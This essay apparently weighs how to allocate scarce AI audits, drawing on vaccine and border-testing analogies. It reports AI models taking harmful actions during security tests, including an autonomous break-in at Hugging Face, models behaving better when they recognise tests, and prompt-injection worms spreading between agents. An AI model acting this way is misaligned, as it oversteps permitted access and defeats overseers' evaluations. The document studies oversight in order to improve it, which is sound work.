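A dose of an effective vaccine protects its recipient within days or weeks, without anyone else having to do anything. An audit protects a system's users only if the developer gives auditors access, the auditors find the flaw, and the developer fixes it in a way that lasts.

### From access to a lasting fix

A developer searching its own records can miss a serious problem. When Anthropic investigated the security-test incidents, it first searched about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents in July 2026. The search relied on an AI agent and missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff noticed the gap in August while gathering material for METR and found a fourth incident, from January, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. Anthropic then scanned about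 481 million transcripts and had its model Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, but found nothing else as serious. In this case, the developer found an incident while preparing for an outside review, before the reviewers had seen the transcripts.

Tests of a model's behaviour can also miss flaws because the model may behave better when it recognises a test. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it disagreed mainly about how reliably Anthropic's tests would detect misalignment, meaning a tendency to act against the developer's intentions.

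A developer may know about a flaw and still not remove it. Anthropic attributed the security-test incidents partly to its models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it acknowledges that it had already described both tendencies in documents published with earlier models. The incidents had a quicker effect. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI both reported slowing part of their training afterwards to improve safety.

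Developers can also dispute a finding. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, describe the dispute over COMPAS, a tool American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that the tool's false alarm rates differed between racial groups, and argued that it discriminated against Black defendants. The developer replied that the tool was fair because its scores were equally well calibrated for each group. Without an agreed standard of fairness, the two sides could draw opposite conclusions from the same data. Vadlamani and colleagues also point out that developers who accept a finding often have to correct a live system too quickly to retrain the whole model.

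Safeguards can stop working too. Anthropic disclosed that one of the classifiers it uses to automatically block dangerous requests had a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). As a result, the company raised its estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons.

Audit yield is the probability that an audit finds a serious flaw and the developer then fixes it. It is the product of three probabilities:

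audit yield = chance of a serious flaw × chance that auditors find it × chance that the developer fixes it

Suppose half of all similar deployments have a serious flaw, auditors find 60% of those flaws, and developers fix half of what the auditors find. Then 15% of audits lead to a fix (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5). Perfect detection would raise that to 25%, and getting developers to fix everything the auditors found would raise it to 30%. With these invented numbers, the power to require fixes would help more than better testing.

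Yield doesn't measure how much harm a fix prevents or how long the fix lasts. An audit that finds nothing also adds nothing to yield, even though a reliable clean result can help a developer or regulator decide whether to allow a release.

### How far a fix reaches

A dose directly protects one person and may protect a few others by slowing the spread of disease. If 2,000 deployments use a model on the developer's servers, auditors have to find a flaw in the model only once, and a single update can protect the users of all 2,000. Downloaded copies of open-weight models are an exception, because each operator has to install the fix.

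But many flaws arise from how a model is connected to tools, data and users, and those connections may differ between deployments. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, reviewed 58 documents on audits of such connections, which they call system integration audits. They compare the problem to the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Boeing had updated the aircraft's control software without adequate review, and pilots had not been trained to counter the resulting errors. Inspecting each part separately might not have revealed the danger.

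AI evaluators mostly inspect the model, which is only one part of the system. Davis and colleagues cite a finding that over 57% of measures for responsible AI target the model, while only 3% target the full system. That is good evidence of a gap in coverage, but we can't use it to estimate what share of serious flaws auditors miss, because it counts measures rather than flaws. Nearly two-thirds of the 58 documents propose an audit method without applying an existing one, so there is little evidence yet on what integration audits find.

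The security-test incidents involved both kinds of flaw, a misconfiguration in the tests and recklessness in the model. One outside partner had built all four tests that Anthropic assessed, so correcting the misconfiguration would make only that partner's tests safer. Making the model less reckless would make it safer wherever people used it.

The difference in reach can outweigh a large difference in yield. Suppose an audit of the shared model has a 5% yield and an audit of one deployment's connections has a 40% yield. If the model's flaw affects all 2,000 deployments, the model audit fixes 100 deployments on average and the connections audit fixes 0.4. The model audit would do better even with a 0.1% yield.

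Auditing the model first is therefore a sensible default, but not always the right choice. The model may have few flaws left to find after earlier audits, or one deployment may be able to cause far more harm than the rest. Some integration flaws also affect many deployments, because those deployments use the same tool.

### How long a result lasts

Some vaccines protect people for years, but an audit's findings can become obsolete as soon as the developer changes the model. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026, covered Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so its conclusions didn't apply to Claude Mythos Preview. METR published an evaluation of Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June and an evaluation of its successor, Mythos 5.1, twelve weeks later, on 1 September.

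An audit can also take so long that much of its useful life is over before anyone reads it. METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's August risk report appeared 97 days after the report's coverage ended on 15 July. Gomez and colleagues cite an interval of roughly 110 days between major releases, so a review that takes 97 days would leave about two weeks before the next model.

Deployments can change even if the model doesn't. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that people find new uses for a system and that the data it receives can change over time, so testing before release can't cover everything it will encounter. An operator can also connect the same model to a new tool, which might immediately make an old integration audit useless.

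Old audits still have some value because they make the next one easier. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Mythos 5.1 and ran only a few tests. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and on what it already knew about earlier models. A fix may also carry over to the next version, but someone has to check that it did.

### Why auditors aren't interchangeable

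The vaccine models can treat the stock as a single number because any dose of the same vaccine can go to any eligible person. Audit hours aren't interchangeable in this way because auditors have different expertise. An expert in biological weapons can't necessarily judge whether a payment system is secure, and someone who can test a chatbot may not know how to detect a model that behaves well only during tests.

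Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists expertise in frontier models and independence from the developer among its requirements for evaluators. The independence requirement rules out people who hold equity in the company, so some of the best-qualified experts may be ineligible. Anthropic uses METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, which are unlikely to be interchangeable.

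Access matters as well as skill. An expert working for the developer, who can inspect the model's internals, might find a flaw that the same expert would miss as an outsider with only an ordinary user's access. A planner therefore has several separate stocks of audit hours, and adding them together can overstate the supply. If the top-ranked system needs a biologist and only security testers are free, the testers should move on to the highest-ranked system they can usefully examine.

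### What an outside review could establish

METR's October review gives a good idea of what auditors can learn from limited access. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. They describe the review as relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but did neither.

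Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. That reason may not hold for the next model. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples missing from the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

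The sensitivity of an audit's methods affects how much a clean result should reassure us. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous flaw. If an audit would detect the flaw half the time, a clean result lowers that chance only to about 5%. If it would detect the flaw 90% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance to about 1%. We can't tell how reassuring a clean result should be without knowing how often the audit would detect the flaw.

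Cotra argues that this is a general problem with audits of whether AI could escape human control. Researchers have no settled way to measure that risk, and companies rarely make standardised claims that an outsider could clearly verify or refute. She thinks third-party audits are valuable but worries that people are planning them before the science is ready. Her objection applies less to ordinary flaws, such as a leaked password or a filter that doesn't work, which an auditor can demonstrate directly.

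More access helps auditors, but the evidence they see may stay private. METR reviewed a different section of the same risk report, on AI that automates AI research, after seeing a private version and extensive other non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In the accompanying *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. As a result, outsiders could read METR's main conclusions but couldn't check much of the evidence behind them.

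### How deep an audit has to be

In some disease models, spreading treatment too thinly achieves almost nothing. Audits can have a similar problem because auditors need time to get access and learn how a system works before they can test it.

In an invented example, that preparation takes five days. Each day of testing afterwards has a 10% chance of exposing a flaw that the auditors haven't yet found. A team has 24 auditor-days to divide equally between deployments, each of which has one serious flaw:

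| Deployments audited | Days spent on each | Days of testing on each | Chance of finding each flaw | Flaws found on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 19 | 86% | 0.86 |
| 2 | 12 | 7 | 52% | 1.04 |
| 3 | 8 | 3 | 27% | 0.81 |
| 4 | 6 | 1 | 10% | 0.40 |

Splitting the team's time between two audits finds the most flaws. Four audits find fewer than half as many flaws as one thorough audit, and with five, preparation would use up all the time before any testing began. Strict proportional allocation could therefore waste hours on small deployments that get less time than preparation requires.

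The minimum depth also depends on what the auditors want to know, because a short audit may be enough to prove that a system is unsafe but will rarely prove that one is safe. CAISI needed only a common jailbreaking technique to show that DeepSeek's models often complied with malicious requests. It is harder to set an upper limit on what a model can do. METR (2026) tried to do this quickly for Claude Mythos 5 with 38 of its hardest software tasks, but the model did too well for the tasks to establish a limit. To establish one through testing alone, METR would have needed to develop more hard tasks.

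Extra depth can even make a conclusion less reliable if it leaves less time to examine other cases. Yang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *DEPTHBENCHCAD*, studied this with five AI systems that write programs for computer-aided design, such as a program that draws a metal bracket. A program may work at first and fail when someone changes a measurement, so the researchers prepared 16 edits for each task. They then asked how best to spend a fixed budget when estimating how often each AI system's programs fail. Their formula for the variance of the estimate, which measures its uncertainty, is:

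variance = *T* / *q* + *G* / (*qg*) + *E* / (*qg*) × (1/*k* − 1/16)

Here *q* is the number of tasks, *g* the number of programs written for each task, and *k* the number of edits checked in each program. *T* measures how much failure rates differ between tasks, *G* how much they differ between programs for the same task, and *E* how much results vary between edits to the same program. Checking more edits per program reduces only the last term. To reduce the others, evaluators need more tasks or more programs.

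Writing a program with one AI system used as much of the evaluators' budget as one check, so raising the number of checks per program from 4 to 16 raised the total per program from 5 units to 17. This cut the number of programs they could test from 184 to 48. They knew exactly how those 48 programs behaved, but the squared error of their estimate for the AI system rose by about 69%. For a second system, the same change cut the error by about 58%. Writing a program with that system used as much of the budget as 16 checks, so the total rose only from 20 units to 32, and results varied enough between edits to make the extra checks worthwhile.

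Yang and colleagues used a pilot study to predict whether deeper checks would help, and were right in nine of ten comparisons in one set of tasks and all ten in another. But a full pilot took two to nearly six times the resources of the evaluation itself, and checking all 16 edits every time did slightly better on average than the plans based on pilots.

The study covers average failure rates and explicitly excludes worst-case risk. An auditor looking for one rare but catastrophic flaw may have good reason to inspect each site more thoroughly. The result applies better to an auditor who wants to know how often a product fails across many hospitals. If the hospitals differ a lot and are cheap to visit, brief checks at many of them will probably be more informative than thorough inspections of a few.

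### Testing travellers at the Greek border

Auditing is more like disease testing than vaccination. A test provides information, but it protects people only if someone acts on the result. It can miss an infection, and its result goes out of date. It also reveals something about similar people, just as a flaw in one deployment can be a reason to suspect others like it.

During the peak season in summer 2020, Greece could test about one in six arriving households for COVID-19. *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning* (Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues, 2021) describes Eva, the system Greece used to choose which travellers to test at all 40 of its points of entry from 6 August to 1 November. Travellers filled in a form at least a day before arrival, and Eva sorted them into types by country and sometimes by region. It estimated the infection rate for each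 type from the previous two weeks of test results. For types with few results, it relied more on the rates for similar countries.

Most tests went to the types with the highest estimated infection rates. If every test had gone to those types, Greece would soon have had no recent data on the others and could have missed a sudden outbreak. Eva therefore used some tests for exploration, which meant testing types whose infection rates were uncertain.

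Eva did not divide tests between the two uses in a fixed ratio. It gave each type a score that rose with both its estimated infection rate and the uncertainty of that estimate, then assigned a test to the type with the highest score. Results took up to two days to arrive, so Eva immediately lowered that type's uncertainty by the amount the result was expected to lower it. It then recalculated the score and assigned the next test. Without this adjustment, the same type would have kept the highest score all day.

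Bastani and colleagues tuned the system so that every traveller type with enough arrivals got at least 500 tests every 14 days. That is roughly enough to distinguish an infection rate of 0.5% from one of 0.1%. Greece was testing about 5,300 travellers a day, so each type's minimum used less than 1% of the two-week supply.

During the peak season, Eva found an estimated 1.85 times as many infected travellers without symptoms as random testing would have. In October, when Greece could test a larger share of arrivals, the estimate was 1.36 times. Targeting was more valuable when tests were scarcer, which is encouraging for audits because they are scarce too. Both ratios are estimates because Greece didn't run the two policies side by side.

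Eva also found more infections than policies that targeted travellers using their home countries' published figures. At the peak, it found 1.45 times as many as a policy based on cases per head, 1.37 times as many as one based on deaths and 1.25 times as many as one based on the share of positive tests. The published figures predicted infection among travellers without symptoms poorly, partly because of reporting delays. Download counts and user numbers could be similarly poor predictors of which AI systems have hidden flaws, although they do show how many people a flaw might affect.

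Auditors can't copy the Greek system directly. They may complete only a few thorough audits in the time Greece took to run thousands of tests, so they can't run 500 on every type of deployment. They also usually can't order a developer to withdraw a product, whereas Greece quarantined travellers who tested positive. They could come closest by running quick automated checks on many deployments, including some of types they know little about, and using the results to choose which ones get a full audit.

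## How AI deployments grow, and which of their harms spread

Greece directed most of its border tests at the types of traveller most likely to be infected, rather than the types whose numbers were rising fastest. An auditor who ranked AI deployments by growth in use would do the opposite, because a count of uses measures the number of people a flaw could harm rather than the number it has harmed.

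The comparison between vaccines and audits fails most seriously on growth, because every new infection in an outbreak is a harm, while most new uses of an AI deployment harm nobody. A deployment's users correspond to a city's residents, so auditing the fastest-growing deployment is like vaccinating the fastest-growing city, whether or not anyone there is ill. Population growth matters to a health planner because more residents will need protection, but it doesn't show where the disease is.

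The spread of an outbreak is more like growth in an AI system's failures than growth in its use. Suppose a scheduling assistant has a million uses a week, grows by 10% a week and fails once in every 10,000 uses. It fails 100 times this week, then 110, 121 and 133 times in the following weeks. A tax assistant also has a million uses a week but isn't growing. It fails only 20 times this week, but people are sharing a trick that gets round its safeguards, so its failures double every week, to 40, 80 and 160. Ranking the two by growth in use or by this week's failures puts the scheduling assistant first. Ranking them by growth in failures puts the tax assistant first, and by the fourth week it is failing more often.

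The number of failures is the number of uses multiplied by failures per use, so the two growth rates combine:

1 + growth in failures = (1 + growth in uses) × (1 + growth in failures per use)

The scheduling assistant's growth comes entirely from new users, while the tax assistant's comes entirely from the system failing more often, which is a stronger reason to investigate quickly.

### What one prevented harm prevents

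Early action is valuable in an epidemic because preventing one infection also prevents those it would have led to. If an outbreak grows at rate *r*, one infected person today leads to about e^(*rt*) infected people after time *t*. In the earlier example of a town with *r* = 0.5 a week, that is about 7 people after four weeks and 55 after eight. The formula works only while nearly everyone is still susceptible. Later, some of the people spared by preventing one infection would catch the disease from somebody else.

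Most harms from AI don't multiply in this way. "AI as Normal Technology", an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a sepsis-prediction tool made by Epic, a supplier of hospital software. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of sepsis cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it relied on information that wouldn't be available when a hospital needed a warning. A missed case can kill a patient, but it doesn't make the tool miss another one. If twice as many hospitals use the tool, it examines about twice as many patients and misses about twice as many cases.

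A chart of incidents doesn't show which of the two kinds of harm is occurring. Suppose a disease and a flawed product each harm 20 people this week, and both numbers rise by 10% a week. If each week's infections cause the next week's, preventing one infection now prevents about 19 over this week and the next ten, including the first, while preventing one harmful use of the product prevents only that one harm.

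Delay harms people in both cases, but it also makes an outbreak harder to stop. If the developer fixes the product ten weeks late, about 320 people suffer harm in the meantime, but the harm stops once the fix works, however long the delay was. If health workers start ten weeks late, they face an outbreak 2.6 times as large.

The epidemic argument for speed therefore doesn't apply to most AI deployments. A weaker argument for auditing growing deployments early is that a fix also protects people who start using the product later, and growth gives some idea of how many of them there will be.

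### AI harms that can multiply

Some AI harms pass from one system to another. An agent is an AI system that can act for its user, for instance by sending emails or running commands. If one agent reads malicious instructions and includes them in its own messages, other agents may follow them and pass them on. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this cascading infection and notes that it can start with another organisation's agent, where the organisation at risk can't see or control it. The harm can reach people who have never used the deployment where it began.

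*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) measured this kind of spread among simulated agents. In 12 runs, 318 agents became infected. 53% of them never infected another agent, while the 20% that infected the most others caused 69% of the transmissions. The reproduction number fell below 1 as the agents ran out of uninfected contacts, and total infections rose roughly linearly rather than exponentially. The paper suggests screening what the most widely read agents share. This resembles giving influenza vaccine to schoolchildren first because they spread the infection most. An auditor would need to know how many other agents read a deployment's output, and couldn't infer that from the deployment's volume or growth rate.

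*AgentWorm* (2026) projects initial reproduction numbers of 2.0 to 4.2 for one such attack, depending on the model, if each infected agent has five contacts. With two contacts, the same calculation gives 0.8 to 1.7, so at the lower end the attack would die out. These projections are a reason to take the risk seriously, but they don't estimate how fast a real attack would spread.

Researchers have also studied agents on Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum designed mainly for AI agents. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) cites a finding by Williams and Ferdinand that nearly all active agents there were connected within a day, although they mostly broadcast messages without replying to each other. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) examined 39,026 posts by 14,490 agents and found that 18.4% contained instructions that could prompt another agent to act. The researchers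 identified instructions by their wording, so the figure includes harmless ones, and it doesn't show that other agents obeyed. These studies show that agents have many opportunities to spread malicious instructions, but the evidence on how often they would do so comes from the simulations.

Where this kind of harm spreads, an early audit can do far more good than you would expect from the number of users. The response also matters, because restarting an infected agent without fixing the flaw leaves it open to the same instructions, like a patient who recovers from gonorrhoea and can catch it again. A lasting fix helps protect the agent from reinfection, much as a vaccine would.

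Compromised shared software can also harm many people, but it usually spreads from a single source. The OpenClaw agent, which became popular in early 2026, lets users install add-ons called skills. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) reports that researchers found more than 230 malicious skills between 27 January and 1 February. These skills imitated useful tools, such as automated cryptocurrency traders.

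A malicious add-on spreads more like food poisoning than influenza, because victims get it from the same supplier and not from each other. Removing it from the supplier's site prevents later installations from that site, whereas cleaning one victim's computer protects only that victim. The exception is when attackers use passwords stolen from victims to publish more malicious add-ons, since each victim can then lead to others.

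Misuse can also spread by imitation. Someone finds a way around a model's safeguards and shows other people, who try it and show others. The jailbreaking technique that CAISI used on DeepSeek's models was already common, so techniques evidently circulate. It would be hard to measure how many further cases each case causes, because some people discover the same trick independently and many may learn it from a single popular post.

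Preventing a misuse is more valuable if other people would have copied it, even if only a few would. If each misuse leads to an average of *R* others and *R* is below 1, a chain of misuse averages 1 / (1 − *R*) cases, including the first. Preventing the first case therefore prevents two cases on average when *R* is 0.5, and ten when *R* is 0.9. If *R* is above 1, the chain can keep growing until it runs out of people or vulnerable systems. A developer who blocks a method of misuse stops it on that system, but people may try it on others.

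### Gradual adoption and sudden jumps

Use can spread from person to person even when harm doesn't. The Bass model, which the marketing scholar Frank Bass published in 1969, assumes that some people adopt a product independently and others because existing users influence them:

new users per week = (*p* + *q* × *N* / *M*) × (*M* − *N*)

Here *N* is the number of people who have adopted the product so far, and *M* is the number who will ever adopt it. *p* measures independent adoption, and *q* measures the influence of existing users. Growth speeds up at first because there are more users to influence others, then slows because fewer people are left to adopt.

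If *p* is zero, the equation also describes an infection from which nobody recovers. But a vaccine interrupts the spread of disease, while an audit only makes the product safer for the people who adopt it, because fixing a flaw doesn't stop users from recommending the product.

Take an invented study assistant with a ceiling of a million pupils, a *p* of 0.002 and a *q* of 0.15 a week:

| Week | Users | New users per week | Growth rate per week |
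|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45,000 | 8,300 | 19% |
| 20 | 208,000 | 26,300 | 13% |
| 30 | 554,000 | 37,900 | 7% |
| 40 | 852,000 | 19,300 | 2% |
| 50 | 963,000 | 5,400 | 0.6% |

The growth rate is highest at the start and falls throughout. The number of new users per week peaks in week 28, when about half the pupils have adopted the assistant, and the total number of users is highest at the end. Ranking by growth rate would therefore favour the assistant when it is new, ranking by new users per week would favour it around week 28, and ranking by total users would favour it when it has almost stopped growing.

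Early figures are also a poor guide to the ceiling. If the ceiling were two million and *p* were half as large, the assistant would have about 45,600 users in week 10 instead of 44,900. No auditor could tell from a difference that small which product would end up twice as large.

ChatGPT's recent growth in the EU looks gradual. OpenAI's second user count, 159 million, is about a third higher than its first. If the two counts measure the same thing half a year apart, the number of users grew by about 1% a week. At that rate, it would take more than a year to double.

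The Knight essay argues that adoption is generally slow, even when a product is free and instantly available, because people must change their habits and organisations must change how they work. It cites an August 2024 study in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. The figures are old, but they show why a count of users can greatly overstate use.

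The argument from habit is weaker when a company switches on an AI feature by default. Suppose an email provider has 50 million customers, and 200,000 of them have turned on a feature that summarises every incoming message. That number is growing by 1% a week. If the provider then turns the feature on for everyone, use rises 250-fold in a day without any customer changing a habit, and the growth rate falls to zero the following week.

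The Bass model can't predict such a jump, because the jump depends on a company's decision and not on users influencing each other. A ranking based on past growth would reflect the feature only after the provider had exposed all 50 million customers to it. But the provider knows the date in advance, and could tell auditors then or switch the feature on for 1% of customers and wait for the results.

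### OpenClaw's growth in early 2026

OpenClaw grew suddenly without being switched on by default. Its developer put it on GitHub, a site for sharing code, in November 2025, according to thevibeish's *openclaw hit 200k stars in 90 days then came the malware*. It gained 25,000 GitHub stars in one day in the last week of January 2026, according to Admin By Request's *OpenClaw Went from Viral AI Agent to Security Crisis*. Stars are bookmarks and don't measure use, but other counts also rose. Moltbook, which grew out of the same community, reported more than 1.5 million agent sign-ups by 2 February, according to *Let There Be Claws* (2026).

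OpenClaw runs on its users' own machines, and many users left it reachable from the public internet. Censys, which scans the internet for such systems, counted a rise from roughly 1,000 exposed copies to over 21,000 in under a week, according to the security company Adversa AI, so the number doubled in about 1.6 days or less. eSecurity Planet's *OpenClaw’s Rapid Rise Exposes Thousands of AI Agents to the Public Internet* reports that Censys gave the later figure for 31 January. By mid-February there were over 135,000 exposed copies, and many required no password or other proof of identity, according to Admin By Request.

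Someone had set up each of the counted copies unsafely, so these numbers are closer to a count of failures than a count of uses. The risk was also greater than with a chatbot, because OpenClaw could read files, send emails and run commands.

The malicious add-ons and a critical vulnerability came to light during or soon after the same surge, two to three months after the project first appeared. The project's popularity may have helped expose the flaws by attracting security researchers, but it also attracted attackers.

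Ranking by growth would have put OpenClaw near the top of an auditor's list in late January, when its volume was still small next to ChatGPT's. But by the time a two-week audit starting on 31 January had finished, about 135,000 copies would already have been exposed. A quick check of the installation settings might have helped more. If safer settings had protected every copy installed after 31 January, they could have prevented up to 114,000 of those exposures, or about five in six. This assumes that the two counts are comparable and that users would have kept the safer settings. The OpenClaw case supports ranking by growth, but only if auditors can respond within days.

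### Making growth wait for an audit

A regulator or developer can sometimes stop an AI system's use from growing until the system is approved. Health authorities can slow an outbreak by closing schools or restricting travel, but they have no equivalent way to cap new infections. Suppose people use a product 10,000 times this week, use doubles every week, and auditors are busy for the next four weeks. Without a limit, people will use it 150,000 times before the audit begins. Capping use at 10,000 a week reduces that to 40,000 without taking any auditor time.

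Since January 2026, the company Doctronic has offered AI prescription renewals in Utah for about 190 medicines, which treat conditions such as high blood pressure and diabetes. The state waived some of its rules for the trial, and either side can end the 12-month agreement at any time, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Doctronic must report every month on how often physicians agree with the AI.

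Oversight of the AI loosens in three phases. Physicians review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before the prescription goes out and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). After that, they check a random sample. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) says the system must show consistent safety in each phase before moving to the next. The AI can't start new prescriptions, change treatment plans or handle controlled substances.

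In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter calling for an immediate suspension. The state refused because physicians were still approving every renewal. Its own status report, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, recorded no reports of serious safety incidents in about three months. An outside red team had found potential vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users much less likely.

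The pilot has stayed small. Between January and September, patients made 2,317 requests and the AI completed fewer than 600, according to data from a local journalists' investigation cited by Nonalgorithmic. In 13 of the reviewed renewals, both physicians disagreed with the AI on safety grounds. Doctronic reports 97% agreement with physicians and no adverse events. The state is only now checking the company's results, with ten volunteer clinicians.

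Limiting growth kept the number of patients at risk low, but it didn't provide an independent audit. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* had criticised the lack of any plan for independent evaluation after deployment. In October, Utah launched further health care pilots with outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*).

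One of the October pilots allows an AI from Nolla Health to issue new prescriptions for acne treatment. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) gives the company's description of the stages:

| Stage | Patients | Minimum length | Physician review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | 4 weeks | Two physicians approve every prescription before the patient gets it |
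| 2 | Up to 500 | 8 weeks | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Beyond the second stage | None given | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every escalation or side effect |

To move up a stage, the company needs at least 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval.

A trial of 500 patients can reveal common problems but not rare ones. If none of the patients has a serious adverse event, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, at the usual 95% confidence limit. If the product later reached 100,000 patients, that rate would mean about 600 serious events. A regulator worried about rare harms would need larger stages or continued monitoring.

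Reviewing 10% of prescriptions also makes the physicians' workload grow with the product. At 1,000 prescriptions a month they would review 100, and at 50,000, 5,000. A random sample of several hundred would estimate the overall error rate fairly well in both cases. A fixed sample could therefore save scarce reviewers' time, but it would catch fewer individual errors.

Holding back a good product's growth delays its benefits. A long queue for audits, for example, would make patients who can't easily take time off work or travel to a doctor wait longer for access to quick renewals. The method also depends on someone having the power to impose a limit. Utah could set conditions because Doctronic needed the state to waive existing rules. Most AI products need no such permission, and nobody could have held OpenClaw to 1,000 copies once its code was public.

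### Harms before release

A model can cause serious harm before the public has access to it. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during safety testing. Axios reported that the models acted autonomously. Like the other security-test incidents of 2026, the breach did not come from a product that customers were using.

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluator Apollo Research, wrote on X that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm." He argued that a capable misaligned model would already cause harm in training or internal tests. Some evaluators therefore want outside testing to happen during training instead of just before release. The Knight essay, published before these incidents, argues instead that the risks of AI come mainly from deployment.

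Hobbhahn's company would benefit from earlier access. Deployment also still matters, because everyday flaws reach far more people through products. But the breach shows that ranking models by use would put even a dangerous unreleased model last, because it has no public volume or growth rate. To decide whether it needs an audit, auditors would have to know what it can do, which systems it can reach and how heavily the developer's own staff and agents use it. Outsiders rarely have that information unless the developer provides it.

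## An allocation rule worked through with numbers

Neither growth nor volume tells auditors how likely an audit is to fix anything, or how much harm the fix would prevent. The following rule combines these considerations. It is an original model with invented figures, and nobody has tested it on real audits:

value of an audit = audit yield × harm per flawed use × future exposure

Audit yield is the chance that an audit finds a serious flaw and the developer fixes it. A flawed use is any use of a deployment while it has the flaw. Many flawed uses do no harm, so harm per flawed use is an average. If a flaw causes one injury per 10,000 uses and each injury costs $5,000, the harm per flawed use is $0.50. Future exposure is the number of uses between when a fix could take effect and when the flaw would have ended anyway, for instance because the developer replaced the product.

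### Counting future uses

Let *N*₀ be the current volume, *T* the week in which a fix would take effect, and *H* the week in which the flaw would have ended anyway. If use grows exponentially at rate *g*, the volume after *t* weeks is *N*₀e^(*gt*). Adding up the uses between *T* and *H* gives:

future exposure = *N*₀ × (e^(*gH*) − e^(*gT*)) / *g*

Growth compounds continuously in this formula, so the same rate produces slightly faster growth than the weekly compounding in the homework assistant example. A *g* of 0.10 adds 10.5% in a week, and a *g* of 0.30 adds 35%. If *g* is zero, the exposure is *N*₀ × (*H* − *T*).

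Suppose auditors are choosing between three deployments. A is an established chatbot with 100 million uses a week, growing by 1% a week. B is a newer writing assistant with 10 million uses, growing by 10%. C is a recently launched agent with 100,000 uses, growing by 30%. An audit that starts today would lead to a fix in week 4.

If the flaws would end in week 26, future exposure is about 2.56 billion uses for A, 1.20 billion for B and 0.81 billion for C. B's weekly volume passes A's at about that time, but its total exposure doesn't catch up until near week 38 because A has far more uses in the earlier weeks.

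Over a 52-week horizon, the formula gives C an exposure of about 2 trillion uses. C would have more than 500 billion uses in the last week, or over 60 for every person on Earth. The 26-week figure was already doubtful, since it requires C to have nearly twice A's volume by week 26.

Growth therefore needs a ceiling. A logistic curve starts out almost exponential and levels off as it approaches a maximum volume *K*:

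volume after *t* weeks = *K* / (1 + (*K*/*N*₀ − 1) × e^(−*gt*))

future exposure = (*K*/*g*) × ln[(e^(*gH*) + *K*/*N*₀ − 1) / (e^(*gT*) + *K*/*N*₀ − 1)]

Suppose B levels off at 200 million uses a week and C at 20 million. A year of growth at 1% a week takes A only to 168 million, so A doesn't need a ceiling.

| Future exposure, in billions of uses | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| To week 26, no ceilings | 2.56 | 1.20 | 0.81 |
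| To week 26, with ceilings | 2.56 | 0.92 | 0.17 |
| To week 52, no ceilings | 6.41 | 17.98 | about 2,000 |
| To week 52, with ceilings | 6.41 | 4.56 | 0.69 |

With its ceiling, B never catches up with A in total exposure, however distant the horizon, as long as A keeps growing.

Over a year, C's exposure depends more on its ceiling than on its growth rate. Doubling the ceiling would raise exposure by 87%, while doubling the growth rate would raise it by 26%. This is awkward for auditors, who can measure recent growth but can only guess at the ceiling.

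### Choosing one deployment to audit

Suppose the auditors have time for only one of the three, and the flaws would otherwise last until week 52. Auditors have already examined A several times, so another audit has a yield of just 2%. Nobody has examined B or C, and the yield for each is 10%. If a flawed use does the same harm in all three, the best choice is the audit that prevents the most flawed uses on average:

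| Deployment | Audit yield | Future exposure | Flawed uses prevented on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 6.41 billion | 128 million |
| B | 10% | 4.56 billion | 456 million |
| C | 10% | 0.69 billion | 69 million |

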